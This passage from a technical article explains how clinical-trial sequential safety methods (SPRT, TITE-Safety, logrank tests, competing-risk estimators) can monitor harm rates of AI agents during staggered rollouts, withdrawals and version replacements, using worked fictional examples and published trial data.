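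This advantage almost vanishes when harms are rare, because harmed users then make up a tiny part of the exposure. For the file agent, the acceptable and excessive rates correspond to about 0.9% and 1.8% of users in a 90-day window. At these rates, each harm event adds 0.70 to the log ratio in TITE-Safety, and each completed window subtracts 0.0091. The constant-rate test, limited to the same window, adds 0.69 and subtracts 0.0090. The two tests would nearly always agree, and risky first weeks would cause false alarms in both. A company worried about these false alarms would need better weights, because switching tests would not help much.

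### How many harms does partial follow-up prevent?

To measure the benefit of using pending patients, Martens and colleagues compared six TITE-Safety rules with yes-or-no versions of the same rules. They simulated each scenario 10,000 times, with recruitment spread evenly over two years. In some scenarios, 30% of patients had a competing event within the window.

The clearest results are for 50 patients and an acceptable rate of 10%. When the true rate was 25% or more, TITE-Safety led to 5–8% fewer toxicities than the yes-or-no rules with a 30-day window, and 15–22% fewer with a 100-day window. The exception was the Pocock rule, which did not consistently reduce toxicities. Power was about the same. The paper's abstract mentions reductions of "20% or more", which describes only the upper end of these results.

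The longer window gives a larger benefit because more patients are pending at any moment. If 50 patients join over two years, one arrives about every 15 days, so around two are partway through a 30-day window at any time, compared with seven for a 100-day window. Faster recruitment also increases the benefit by leaving more patients pending. In a software rollout, thousands of users can start on one day, so a yes-or-no rule would have no outcomes to evaluate until the first window ended.

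The savings are real only if harms are reported soon after they happen and the rule is checked promptly. Martens and colleagues recommend automated checks for this reason. Late reports would also bias the test, because a unit with an unreported harm counts as pending and unharmed, and its weight grows every day.

The constant-rate rules achieved similar savings. *Sequential monitoring of time-to-event safety endpoints in clinical trials* found that they led to up to 20% fewer toxicities than yes-or-no rules. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using follow-up time at all, which Kim and Han also do when they monitor event rates. TITE-Safety mainly adds an allowance for competing events and is less sensitive to timing when harms are common.

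### Why the SPRT gives up some power

Rules other than the SPRT can also use the effective sample size. Martens and colleagues compared the SPRT with three of them, and the four rules differ mainly in how large an excess they require early and late in a trial.

The *Pocock* rule applies the same significance level at every look, so harms must always exceed the expected number by the same number of standard errors. This rule is easy to trigger early, when one standard error is less than one patient. An *O'Brien-Fleming* rule requires the same number of excess harms at every look. It is strict early and lenient late, because five more harms than expected would be very surprising among ten patients but less surprising among 200. The truncated SPRT lies between the two. In the example with 20 deployments, the excess it requires rises steadily from 2.3 harm events at the start to 5.6 at the limit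 of 50.

A Bayesian rule starts from a prior belief about $p$, which investigators can express as a number of imaginary earlier patients, $k$ of them harmed and $m$ unharmed. After $D$ harms and an effective size of $\tilde n$, the updated belief is a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion:

$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(k+D,\; m+\tilde n-D)$$

The rule stops the trial when the probability that $p$ exceeds $p_0$ reaches a cutoff. With ten imaginary deployments, one of them harmed, the 20-deployment example gives Beta(4, 20) and an 81% probability that the true rate is above 10%. According to *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, the cutoff is usually between 80% and 95%, and investigators should set it by simulating the trial. A result of 81% could therefore stop one trial and not another. The intraoperative radiotherapy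 trial has a lower cutoff, 70%, but applies it to the probability that the rate exceeds 40%, which is above the 25% the investigators expect. That trial stops if two of the first three patients are harmed.

All these rules allow the same 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of a false alarm early in the trial counts toward that allowance. In the simulations, the Pocock rule used at least half of its allowance on the first tenth of the patients. After that it required very strong evidence to raise an alarm, so it had the lowest power and one of the highest numbers of toxicities. Very early data contain too little information to justify using so much of the allowance.

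The O'Brien-Fleming rule keeps most of its allowance for false positives until late in the trial. This gave it the highest power, for much the same reason that a single test at the end of a trial is the most powerful test possible with a given number of patients. But patients continue to suffer harm in the meantime. The SPRT uses more of its allowance early, when the data are already informative. It therefore stops many dangerous trials sooner, but misses some that a stricter final test would have caught.

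The choice of $p_1$ determines where an SPRT falls on this trade-off. Martens and colleagues tried a rate that a single test at the end would detect with 65% power and a higher rate that it would detect with 95% power. The higher rate made the rule more aggressive early on and led to the fewest toxicities of any rule they tested, but gave slightly less power than the lower rate.

### The transplant trial

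Martens and colleagues also redesigned the safety rules of a real trial, BMT CTN 0601, which gave bone marrow transplants to children with severe sickle cell disease. The trial had a target of 30 patients over four years. Its investigators monitored three harms up to day 100: death, rejection of the transplant, and severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. For each harm, they used a truncated SPRT on yes-or-no outcomes, with a false-alarm probability of 8%.

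The redesign lowered this to 5% and used partial follow-up. For graft-versus-host disease, the acceptable rate was 15%, and the simulations assumed that another 10% of patients would die without developing it.

| | O'Brien-Fleming | Bayesian | Truncated SPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping at a true rate of 15% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Probability of stopping at 25% | 38.7% | 38.8% | 33.0% |
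| Probability of stopping at 35% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| Expected cases at 35% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Expected patients enrolled at 35% | 20.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Expected duration at 35% (days) | 998 | 922 | 881 |

A true rate of 35% would produce 10.5 cases among 30 patients if there were no stopping rule, so every rule prevents at least a third of them. Compared with O'Brien-Fleming, the SPRT prevents almost one more case on average and shortens the trial by nearly four months, but it misses the excess in about 25% of trials instead of 18%.

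Martens and colleagues prefer the Bayesian rule here because it leads to about half a case fewer than O'Brien-Fleming and loses little power. In their general discussion, however, they suggest that rules with fewer toxicities may be better than more powerful ones, since the purpose of monitoring is to protect patients quickly. The choice depends on what happens after a missed alarm. An extra seven percentage points of power could easily be worth one more case in the trial if the treatment then goes to thousands of people, but stopping early matters more if a larger study comes next.

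If the true rate is 25%, all three rules miss the excess more than 60% of the time. No choice of boundary can make up for having only 30 patients, and a trial of this size that ends without an alarm is weak evidence that the rate is acceptable.

The actual trial gave transplants to 29 patients. None died by day 100, five developed severe graft-versus-host disease and three rejected the transplant. The original rules did not stop the trial, and none of the redesigned ones would have. The trial is therefore useful for demonstrating the calculations, but it cannot show whether the new method would have caught a real danger sooner.

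Martens and Lian (2025), in *Create and Evaluate Stopping Rules for Safety Monitoring*, document stoppingrule, a public package for doing these calculations in the statistical language R. It covers yes-or-no, constant-rate and TITE-Safety rules. The user enters the maximum number of patients, the acceptable probability of harm, the false-alarm probability and the type of rule, and the package returns the number of harms that should stop the trial at each effective size. For example, the Bayesian rule for graft-versus-host disease stops the trial at four cases if the effective size is below 7, and at ten cases when it reaches 30. Other functions simulate how a rule would perform with a given window, recruitment period, frequency of competing events and timing of harms.

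The package builds a separate rule for each harm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of harms monitored. If the three harms in the transplant trial were independent, that chance would have been 22% under the original rules and would still be 14% under the redesigned ones. For a company that monitored ten independent kinds of AI harm at 5% each, it would be 40%. Martens and colleagues plan to develop a joint rule that accounts for how harms occur together, and they know of no published work on the problem.

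## Do the error guarantees hold when systems start at different dates?

Martens and colleagues used simulations to check that the false alarm rate stays near its target when patients enter at different dates. The constant-rate test has a proof that covers every pattern of start dates, but the proof holds only if the company knows the acceptable rate in advance. A company that has to learn the normal pattern of risk from a comparison group can lose the guarantee, for reasons that statisticians worked out in the 1980s.

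### When the company knows the acceptable rate

If $n$ people are using an AI agent on a given morning and the acceptable rate is $\lambda_0$ harm events per user-day, the expected number of harm events that day is $n\lambda_0$. The sum of these daily figures is the expected count to date, $E$. Let $D$ be the actual count. If the true rate is $\lambda_0$, the expected change in $D - E$ today is zero whatever has happened so far, so $D - E$ is a martingale in calendar time. *Sequential Analysis of Cox Model under Response Dependent Allocation* (Luo, Xu and Ying, 2011) proves this for patients who join a study one at a time, even if each patient's hazard depends on the time since entry. The main condition is that start dates and treatments depend only on what has already happened.

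The likelihood ratio has the same property. Let $r$ be the excessive rate divided by the acceptable one. A day with $k$ harm events multiplies the ratio by

$$r^{k}\,e^{-(r-1)n\lambda_0}$$

Under the acceptable rate, $k$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $n\lambda_0$, so the average of $r^k$ is $e^{(r-1)n\lambda_0}$. This cancels the other exponential in the day's factor, so the factor averages exactly 1 for any number of users. Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm probability as before. For the gambler who started with $1, the number of users sets the size of each day's bet, which doesn't affect whether the game is fair.

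Multiplying the daily factors gives

$$\ln\Lambda = D\ln r-(r-1)E$$

With a constant rate, $E$ is $\lambda_0$ times the exposure, which gives the formula from the file-agent example. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive the formula for events whose known rate rises and falls over time. They wanted to monitor crash reports and support calls from people who had received an experimental change to a product.

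### Widening a rollout because no harm has appeared

The 5% limit on false alarms still holds when the number of users depends on earlier outcomes, because the argument above requires only that the lab choose each day's number of users without knowing that day's outcomes. For example, if a lab gives the money-transfer agent to 10,000 people and doubles the number after every week without a harm event, the number of users in week five depends on the outcomes of weeks one to four. This would invalidate methods that treat each user's data as independent of everyone else's. Luo and colleagues describe the same difficulty in trials that choose a new patient's treatment according to how earlier patients fared.

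The time to a decision does depend on the schedule. If harms occur at the excessive rate, the alarm-only test for this agent needs an average of about 7.8 million user-days of exposure under any schedule that keeps the agent in use. That takes 78 days with 100,000 users, but more than two years if the lab reacts to an early harm by freezing the rollout at 10,000 users.

Adaptive widening also distorts estimates of the harm rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 per million user-days and the lab begins with 1 million user-days. If no harm occurs, it widens the rollout and collects another 9 million. Otherwise it collects only 1 million more. About 37% of such rollouts get widened, and their estimated rate (harm events divided by user-days) averages 0.90 per million. The estimate averages 1.29 in the others and 1.15 overall. The widened rollouts look 10% safer than they are because only rollouts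 that start without harm get widened. Across many rollouts, though, the totals average 4.94 harm events and 4.94 million user-days, which matches the true rate, as the martingale property requires.

An interval that remains valid under continuous monitoring is safer to report than a single estimate. Lindon and Kallus construct one by keeping every rate that an anytime-valid test has not rejected. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true rate throughout monitoring. For deployment C in the file-agent example, with 6 harm events in 29,900 user-days, their formula gives 0.3 to 5.5 per 10,000 user-days with its tuning constant set to 1. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for a single planned look, is 0.7 to 4.4 per 10,000 user-days.

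The error guarantees hold only if the acceptable harm rate is right for whoever is using the agent on each day. A lab might start with careful in-house testers and then open the agent to the public. The harm rate could rise for that reason alone, and the test would signal an excess even if the software had not changed.

### An SPRT for slow recruitment

Kim and Han's *Sequential Event Rate Monitoring* applies the constant-rate SPRT to trials with staggered entry. Its statistic is the log ratio above, which investigators update whenever a new patient joins, then daily or weekly once recruitment ends. The paper introduces new boundaries that correct for overshoot. To derive them, Kim and Han ran 500,000 simulations at each of many rate ratios and fitted simple formulae to the results. In their main example, the boundaries on the log scale are 2.67 and −2.15 instead of Wald's 2.89 and −2.25,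 so the test finishes sooner.

Most of their results concern a rate that is too low, because a trial with too few events cannot show whether a treatment works. When they tested for a 25% shortfall, the average error probabilities were 0.056 and 0.091, against targets of 0.05 and 0.10. The corrected boundaries therefore come close to the targets but, unlike an alarm boundary of $1/\alpha$, do not guarantee a limit on the error probability.

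The simulations also show how little the speed of recruitment matters to the amount of evidence a decision needs. These are the averages for 4,500 patients, 5% of whom are expected to have an event within the average follow-up time:

| Recruitment period | Mean day of decision | Mean number of events at decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 537 | 50 |
| 2 years | 748 | 51 |
| 3 years | 931 | 50 |

Slower recruitment delayed the decision by more than a year on average without making it less accurate. The number of events at the decision varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 33.

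Kim and Han also replayed the data from a large heart-disease trial, SOLVD-P. The test accepted the planned event rate about 18 months after the first patient joined, when 1,410 patients (31% of the target) had enrolled and 51 of them had experienced an event. The estimated three-year mortality was 15.1% at that point and 14.4% in the full data.

The simulations most relevant to harm monitoring are those that test for a higher rate. Kim and Han simulated increases of 20% to 50%, with 20% of patients dropping out at random. False alarms occurred in 3.7% to 4.6% of runs, below the 5% target, but the test missed 12% to 14.1% of real increases instead of 10%, so random dropout slightly reduced its power. Dropout related to the risk of harm could worsen the error rates more, but these simulations did not include it.

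A hazard that changes with time since entry is a bigger problem. When Kim and Han made the hazard fall steeply after entry, the false-alarm probability rose well above its target and power fell. They warn that the method may not suit such settings, though they tested this only for the version that looks for a lower rate.

### Risk that changes with time since launch

A test for excess harm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the riskier first month at deployment A is normal for the file-managing agent, so the acceptable rate is 2 per 10,000 user-days in a user's first 30 days and 0.8 afterwards. If the company doubles its user base every month, half of its users are always in their first month, so the overall acceptable rate is 1.4. If this growth continued, an alarm-only test that assumes a constant acceptable rate of 1 and an excessive rate of 2 would have about a 75% chance of eventually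 raising an alarm, even though users at every stage face only the acceptable risk. Expanding a rollout because no harm has appeared makes this error more likely, since each expansion brings in more first-month users.

The solution is to calculate $E$ from the time each user has spent with the agent. The company multiplies first-month exposure by one rate and later exposure by the other. The proof still applies, because the expected number for today depends only on who is using the agent and when they started. With these rates, the three deployments look like this on 1 July:

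| Deployment | Harm events | Expected at a constant rate | Expected with a riskier first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| B | 9 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| C | 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

C's likelihood ratio for a doubled rate drops from 3.2 to 0.16, below the lower boundary of 0.21, so the two-sided test would accept C's harm rate as normal. $E$ can account for known changes in calendar time, such as heavier use before a tax deadline, in the same way.

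The company must fix these rates before it looks at the data. If it took the first-month rate from A's records and treated it as certain when testing A, C or the whole rollout, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### When the company needs a comparison group

If nobody knows how risk changes after launch, the company can instead compare two groups of users, for example by giving some a new version of the agent and leaving others on the old one. The standard method is the *logrank test*. It takes the harm events in order and compares the group each one came from with the numbers at risk in each group at that moment. The underlying hazard can take any shape because it cancels out of the comparison.

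*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and Ly, 2024) develops a logrank test that researchers can monitor continuously. Suppose 100 users of each version are at risk when someone suffers harm. If the versions are equally risky, the harmed person is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version doubles the hazard, the probability that the person was using it is two-thirds. A harm in the new group therefore multiplies the evidence for a doubling by 1.33, and one in the old group multiplies it by 0.67. These factors average 1 under equal risk, so the running product is a martingale and the usual alarm threshold of 20 applies.

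The test works if everyone starts together. With staggered entry, it has to compare users who have had the agent for the same length of time, so new arrivals change earlier comparisons. Suppose all 200 users start on 1 January and a user of the new version suffers harm on day 10. On 1 February, another 300 people start with the old version. By 11 February they have also reached day 10, so the comparison for that harm event becomes 100 users of the new version against about 400 of the old. The event's factor rises from 1.33 to 1.67 a month after the event, without any new harm.

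The logrank statistic adds up observed minus expected harm events in the new group, so the same event that counted for 1 − 100/200 = 0.5 now counts for 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. Once the newcomers have reached day 10, every harm that the first 200 users suffered by that day counts for 0.3 more, whichever version they had. Each harm among the newcomers by the same day counts for −0.2. Under equal risk, the 300 newcomers should have 1.5 times as many harms by day 10 as the first 200 users, so the two effects cancel on average. But if the first 200 users had an unusually high number of early harms by chance, the upward revisions will probably outweigh the newcomers' contribution. Anyone who knew the true hazard could predict this rise, so the statistic is not a martingale and Ville's inequality does not apply.

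Arjas and Haara (1987), in *A Logistic Regression Model for Hazard*, trace the problem to aligning people by time since entry, which puts events in a different order from the one in which they happened.

### What the 1980s results established

Two papers showed that the logrank test remains usable in large trials with staggered entry, where subjects join at different dates. In *Sequential Analysis of the Proportional Hazards Model*, Sellke and Siegmund (1983) studied the score process, a running total that reduces to the logrank statistic when two groups with equal risk are compared. They showed that the score process is approximately a martingale under staggered entry. In large samples, it behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent steps, when time is measured by the information collected instead of by the calendar. Statisticians can then use Pocock's or O'Brien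 and Fleming's stopping boundaries.

Slud (1984), in *Sequential Linear Rank Tests for Two-Sample Censored Survival Data*, proved that if the two groups have the same risk, successive changes in the logrank statistic are uncorrelated. The result is exact and holds for almost any pattern of arrival, treatment allocation and loss to follow-up. It is weaker than showing that the statistic has no predictable drift. In the example, the statistic's past value doesn't help in a straight-line forecast of its next change, but the total number of early harms does help. Slud also proved a large-sample approximation, and Gu and Lai (1991), in *Weak Convergence of Time-Sequential Censored Rank Statistics with Applications to Sequential Testing*, later developed a general theory of such approximations for rank-based tests.

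Ter Schure and colleagues cite both papers when explaining a limit of their own test. They say that martingale properties do not hold in general when patients enter at different dates and time is measured from each patient's entry, and that researchers are still studying which cases are safe. Their guarantee for small samples is therefore unavailable in the setting most like a software rollout.

### Ways to compare groups that start at different dates

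Ter Schure and colleagues describe two arrangements that keep the exact guarantee. One uses calendar time, so a user joins the comparison on the date they start using the agent, and each harm event is compared with everyone using it that day. Later arrivals cannot alter earlier comparisons. This suits risks that depend mainly on the date, such as infection during a pandemic or, for software, a new kind of attack. It is misleading when risk depends on how long someone has used the agent and one group is newer. In June, C's users were in their first month while A's were in their sixth. With the rates above, C would look 2.5 times as dangerous as A, even though the two have the same risk after the same length of use.

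Arjas and Haara also keep events in calendar order, but they include time since entry in a model of each person's daily risk, alongside the date and other factors. This accounts for the effect of inexperience and preserves the martingale if the model and its coefficients are right. Researchers have to estimate the coefficients, and Arjas and Haara rely on large-sample theory for that step.

The other exact method is to compare users only within their launch cohort. Everyone in a cohort starts together, so no newcomer can change an earlier comparison, and the company can combine the evidence across cohorts. Each cohort must contain both versions. If firm A had only the old version and firm C only the new one, neither would add evidence to a stratified test. Small cohorts also waste data, because a harm event adds no evidence if all the users still at risk in that cohort have the same version.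 The method therefore works best for a few large launches in which the company randomly assigns the versions, and worst for a service that a handful of people join every day.

Large trials mostly use the approximations instead. Luo and colleagues extended Sellke and Siegmund's result to trials in which treatment assignment depends on earlier outcomes, assuming that many people enter within a fixed period. In *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to cancer trials in which each analysis takes place after a set number of events. Their simulations confirm error control in moderate to large samples. They also cite earlier work showing that calendar-date information can bias such an analysis, because the date follow-up stops depends on the events.

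The approximations are less reassuring for rare AI harms because accuracy matters most early in monitoring, when there may be only five or ten harm events. Ter Schure and colleagues note that standard sequential methods can also fail to control false alarms when the groups are very unequal in size. A cautious rollout may create this imbalance by giving the new version to only 1% of users.

Some statistics lack even approximately independent steps. *Independent increments and group sequential tests* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2025) gives two examples: a version of the Wilcoxon test that gives early events more weight, and the difference in average event-free time up to a limit. With staggered entry, early looks can measure event-free time only over a short period, so the quantity under study changes from look to look. Tsiatis and Davidian prove that suitable weighted sums of the results so far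 always have independent steps. Suppose the statistic has variance 1 at the first look and 2 at the second, with a covariance of 0.8. Independent steps would require a covariance of 1. Replacing the second value with 0.29 times the first plus 0.88 times the second raises the covariance to about 1. Standard boundaries then apply, but the variances are large-sample estimates, so the method doesn't solve the problem of very few events.

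Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, question whether online services should compare users by time since entry. They argue that users who join at different times differ too much, and their surroundings change too much, for early users' outcomes to predict those of later users. They therefore estimate only how many events would have occurred by today if everyone who has joined so far had received one version or the other, which leaves random assignment as the only source of chance. They prove that the error in the estimated difference between versions is not a martingale under any definition of what is known at each moment, but that the error for each version taken separately can be. They therefore build an always-valid interval for each version, with half the error allowance each, and combine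 the two. The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, and they cover harm only up to the present date, so they don't estimate what will happen when the newest users reach their sixth month.

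## What if a system is withdrawn or replaced before any harm occurs?

The tests so far stop adding to a user's exposure when observation ends, whatever the reason. But a record without a harm event can end in three quite different ways:

- The analysis date arrives. The user carries on, and the analyst could learn more by waiting. This administrative censoring normally causes no bias.
- The analyst loses sight of a user who may still be exposed. For example, a customer might switch off logging while the agent keeps working. If customers do this because the agent has worried them, the censoring is *informative*, meaning that it is related to the risk of harm.
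- A *competing event* makes the harm impossible. An agent that the company has withdrawn can't delete any more files.

### Two measures of risk

With competing events, there are two separate questions about risk. One is how quickly harm occurs among systems still in use, which the *cause-specific hazard* answers. The other is what proportion of all the systems will have caused harm by a given time, which is the cumulative incidence. Micoli, Crippa and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based Bayesian predictive probability of success for interim monitoring of clinical trials*, give the standard definitions. For harm, written $h$, and withdrawal, written $w$, they are

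$$\lambda_h(t)=\lim_{dt\downarrow 0}\frac{\Pr(\text{harm by } t+dt \mid \text{running and unharmed at } t)}{dt}$$

$$F_h(t)=\int_0^t \lambda_h(u)\,S(u)\,du,\qquad S(u)=\exp\left(-\int_0^u [\lambda_h(v)+\lambda_w(v)]\,dv\right)$$

$S(u)$ is the probability that a deployment is still running and has caused no harm by time $u$. It depends on the hazard of harm and the hazard of withdrawal or replacement, so the cumulative incidence of harm depends on both too.

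Take a fictional company with 1,000 deployments of an AI agent. The hazard of harm is 0.01 per month and the hazard of withdrawal is 0.10 per month. Over 12 months, the formula gives

$$F_h(12)=\frac{0.01}{0.11}\left(1-e^{-0.11\times 12}\right)=6.7\%$$

On average, 67 of the 1,000 deployments cause harm within the year, the company withdraws 666 before they cause any harm, and 267 are still running at the end of the year. Harm therefore comes first in about one in eleven of the 73% of deployments that either cause harm or are withdrawn.

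An analyst might instead treat the withdrawals as censored and use the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, the usual method for estimating the probability of getting through a period without an event. One minus this probability is $1-e^{-0.12}$, or 11.3%, which would mean 113 harmful deployments, when there are really only 67. The 11.3% is an estimate of the share of deployments that would have caused harm if the company had withdrawn none, assuming the withdrawn ones were as risky as the rest.

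The *Aalen-Johansen estimator* gives the cumulative incidence of harm without assuming constant hazards. Suppose one of ten deployments causes harm in month 2, the company withdraws four in month 3, and one of the remaining five causes harm in month 6. The first harm adds 1/10 to the estimate. Half the deployments are still running just before the second harm, so it adds 1/2 × 1/5, for a total of 20%. Kaplan-Meier gives 1 − (9/10 × 4/5), or 28%, because it assumes that the four withdrawn deployments would have caused harm at the same rate as the five that stayed. If those four had instead been in use for only three months by the analysis date, 28% would be the right estimate.

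### How fast withdrawal can hide a dangerous system

Changing the withdrawal rate changes the cumulative incidence even if the agent behaves exactly as before. These are the averages for 1,000 deployments over 12 months:

| Harm per month | Withdrawal per month | Deployments harmed | Exposure (months) | Harm events per month of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 113 (11.3%) | 11,308 | 0.01 |
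| 0.01 | 0.10 | 67 (6.7%) | 6,662 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 31 (3.1%) | 3,148 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 61 (6.1%) | 3,058 | 0.02 |

The agent in the last row is twice as dangerous as the one in the second row, but its cumulative incidence is slightly lower because the company withdraws it three times as fast. A test that accepts a cumulative incidence of 6.7% will usually raise no alarm about the more dangerous agent. TITE-Safety behaves this way because it counts a withdrawn unit as settled without harm. Conversely, if the company stops withdrawing deployments, the cumulative incidence rises to 11.3% and the test may signal an excess, although the agent is no more dangerous than before.

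A test on the harm rate avoids both errors. Withdrawal removes a deployment's future exposure along with its future harms, so the rate among the remaining deployments stays the same. For the agent in the last row, the log ratio for a doubled rate averages about 12 by the end of the year, far above the alarm-only threshold of 3.0. The false-alarm guarantee also holds when systems are withdrawn, for the same reason it holds for a rollout that widens when no harm has appeared.

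Cumulative incidence is still the better measure of total damage, because withdrawal prevents harm. A company also needs it for forecasting, which requires modeling withdrawals as well as harms. Micoli and colleagues made such a forecast for a COVID-19 trial in which death competed with recovery. About 15 weeks after the first patient joined the cyclosporine group, 34 of its 58 patients had recovered and 7 had died. In the control group, 47 of 75 had recovered and 12 had died. The trial's monitoring committee wanted to know whether cyclosporine could still succeed. Micoli and colleagues fitted a separate hazard to each kind of event and simulated the rest of the trial many times. They drew the time of each patient's event from the sum of the two hazards, then chose its type with probabilities proportional to each hazard.

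### What the SAVVY project found

The SAVVY project of Rufibach and colleagues measured how much the choice of method matters in real drug trials. Nine drug companies and one academic trial centre ran the same programs on their own data and sent back only summary results. The project then compared each method with the Aalen-Johansen estimator for the 186 types of side effect. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2020), in the SAVVY paper subtitled *Estimation of adverse event risks*, report these averages for patients on the experimental treatments:

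| Method | Allows for censoring | Allows for competing events | Average ratio to Aalen-Johansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple share of patients harmed | No | Yes | 0.97 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | Yes | No | 1.21 |
| Constant harm rate alone | Yes | No | 2.10 |
| Constant rates for harm and competing events | Yes | Yes | 1.13 |

The last row uses the formula that gave 6.7% in the example. Assuming constant hazards made the estimates 13% too high on average, and also ignoring competing events more than doubled them.

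Individual errors could be far larger. One side effect occurred in three of 274 patients, while 197 had a competing event first. The simple proportion of patients affected was 1.1%, the Aalen-Johansen estimate was 3.7%, and one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 20.8%. At least one of the three cases must have come late, when few patients were still under observation, so it had a large effect on both estimates. All three figures are imprecise because they are based on only three cases.

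The simple share did well on average partly because all the trials had finished and because competing events ended observation for about half the patients, which left fewer to be censored. Stegherr and colleagues warn that the methods may compare differently at a safety check during a trial, when the amount of censoring may be different. The warning also applies to a company monitoring a rollout, because it always checks while observation is still under way.

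Rufibach and colleagues looked at six drug safety guidelines. All six noted that follow-up times vary, and four suggested Kaplan-Meier or a similar method, but none mentioned competing events.

### Comparing two versions while withdrawals continue

A company that compares an old and a new version again has to choose between cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that the logrank test compares cause-specific hazards if it treats competing events as censored. Statisticians often compare cumulative incidence with Gray's test, from *A Class of K-Sample Tests for Comparing the Cumulative Incidence*.

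Gray's test instead uses the *subdistribution hazard*, which keeps withdrawn deployments in the denominator. In the example with 6.7% cumulative incidence, this hazard falls from 0.010 per month at launch to 0.003 at month 12, although the agent is just as dangerous to those still using it. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* favours the cause-specific hazard for causal questions, such as whether obesity leads to deaths from heart disease. Whether a new version causes more harm is also a causal question.

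In practice, the two measures often give different results. Rufibach and colleagues sorted 94 side effects into four categories, from no effect to a major one, first by the ratio of hazards and then by the ratio of cumulative incidences. Thirty changed category. The main reason is probably that competing events were generally less frequent under the experimental treatment. Rufibach and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the hazards of all competing events, at least for side effects of special interest.

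Both comparisons can be made sequentially. Logan and Zhang (2013) showed that, in large samples, Gray's test and a comparison of cumulative incidence at one fixed time both have the independent increments that the usual group sequential boundaries require. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* refers readers to their procedures but adds that, in group sequential designs generally, the size of each stage must not depend on the effects observed so far unless the researchers fixed the weight of each stage in advance. A company that widens or pauses its rollout in response to the harms it sees would break this condition.

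These methods count only the first harm event for each patient, but an AI agent may delete a user's files several times before the company withdraws it. *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Composite Endpoints* (Lian and Martens, 2026) provides software that tests the average number of events per unit when events can recur until a final event stops them and units enter at different times.

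### When early warning signs end observation

The likelihood for a constant harm rate assumes that censored users face the same risk as those who remain. This assumption fails if near misses cause users to leave.

Suppose another fictional agent has an acceptable harm rate of 0.01 per month, but its true rate at launch averages 0.02. One deployment in ten is badly set up and has a rate of 0.11, while the others have a rate of 0.01. The badly set-up deployments produce alarming near misses, and after two weeks those customers switch off logging but keep using the agent. With 1,000 deployments and no withdrawals, the averages after a year are:

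| | All harm events | Harm events in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments harmed | 175 | 107 |
| Exposure (months) | 10,843 | 10,226 |
| Log ratio for a doubled rate | 13 | −28 |

The complete data would easily set off an alarm, but the logs make the agent look acceptable. Collecting more logs wouldn't help because the users at greatest risk are missing from them. The measured rate can also be biased upward. If near misses scare off careful users but not reckless ones, the rate will rise without any change in the software.

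The company cannot tell from the logs alone which of these is happening. It could recalculate the test on the pessimistic assumption that all 95 lost deployments caused harm on the day logging stopped. The log ratio would then be about 38 instead of −28, so the result depends almost entirely on what happened to the lost deployments. It would be better to contact the customers who had those deployments and find out.

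If the customers had stopped using the agent altogether, the later harms would not have happened. The low rate would then correctly describe the use that remained. But it would be a poor guide to how the agent would perform elsewhere, particularly for customers who don't react to near misses.

Early withdrawal can also bias comparisons between versions. If engineers watch a new version closely and roll it back at the first near miss, they remove its riskiest deployments early. The old version's risky deployments stay in use, so it may look worse for that reason alone.

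### Which endings count as competing events?

Medical researchers don't fully agree on what a competing event is. Rufibach and colleagues quote a definition that includes any event that "fundamentally alters the probability of occurrence" of the one under study, which could include a software patch. In their own analysis, they also counted a patient's departure as a competing event if the reason might relate to the disease or the treatment's safety, because side effects were no longer recorded after the patient left. Doing the same in AI monitoring would be risky, because a user can disappear from the logs and remain exposed.

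The classification below is a proposal for AI systems, not an established standard. It is based on whether the version under test can still cause the harm.

| What happens | Can this version still cause the harm? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The company retires the system | No | Competing event |
| A user closes their account | Usually not | Competing event, with the reason |
| The company patches the system | Yes, perhaps at a new rate | Continue, or start a new record if the patch could affect the harm |
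| The company rolls back to an older version | No | Competing event for the newer version; exposure to the older one resumes |
| A user leaves after a near miss | Only if use continues unseen | Competing event if use has stopped, otherwise informative censoring |
| A user leaves because of the harm itself | It already has | Harm event |
| A new version replaces the old one | No | Competing event for the old version; new record for the new one |

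Some harms are discovered only after a system is withdrawn. A user may close an account in May and discover in July that the agent deleted a file in April. The company should therefore keep accepting reports after a withdrawal and record each harm by the date it happened. If an agent leaves behind faulty code that can cause harm later, retiring the agent isn't a competing event for that harm.

The last row of the table also depends on what the company is testing. If it is testing whether its service as a whole is acceptable, replacing the model doesn't end the test, because users can still suffer the same harm.

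### Should a new version start a new record?

Versions can be short-lived. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released in November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon replaced another of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, in the Gemini app, where Argon had therefore lasted at most about seven weeks. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that Google's chart of the Gemini 4 models no longer included Argon. Some of the four models remain available side by side, though, so frequent releases don't always mean short lifetimes. Google's smaller models were released at a similar pace earlier in the year. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came three weeks after 3.7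 Flash.

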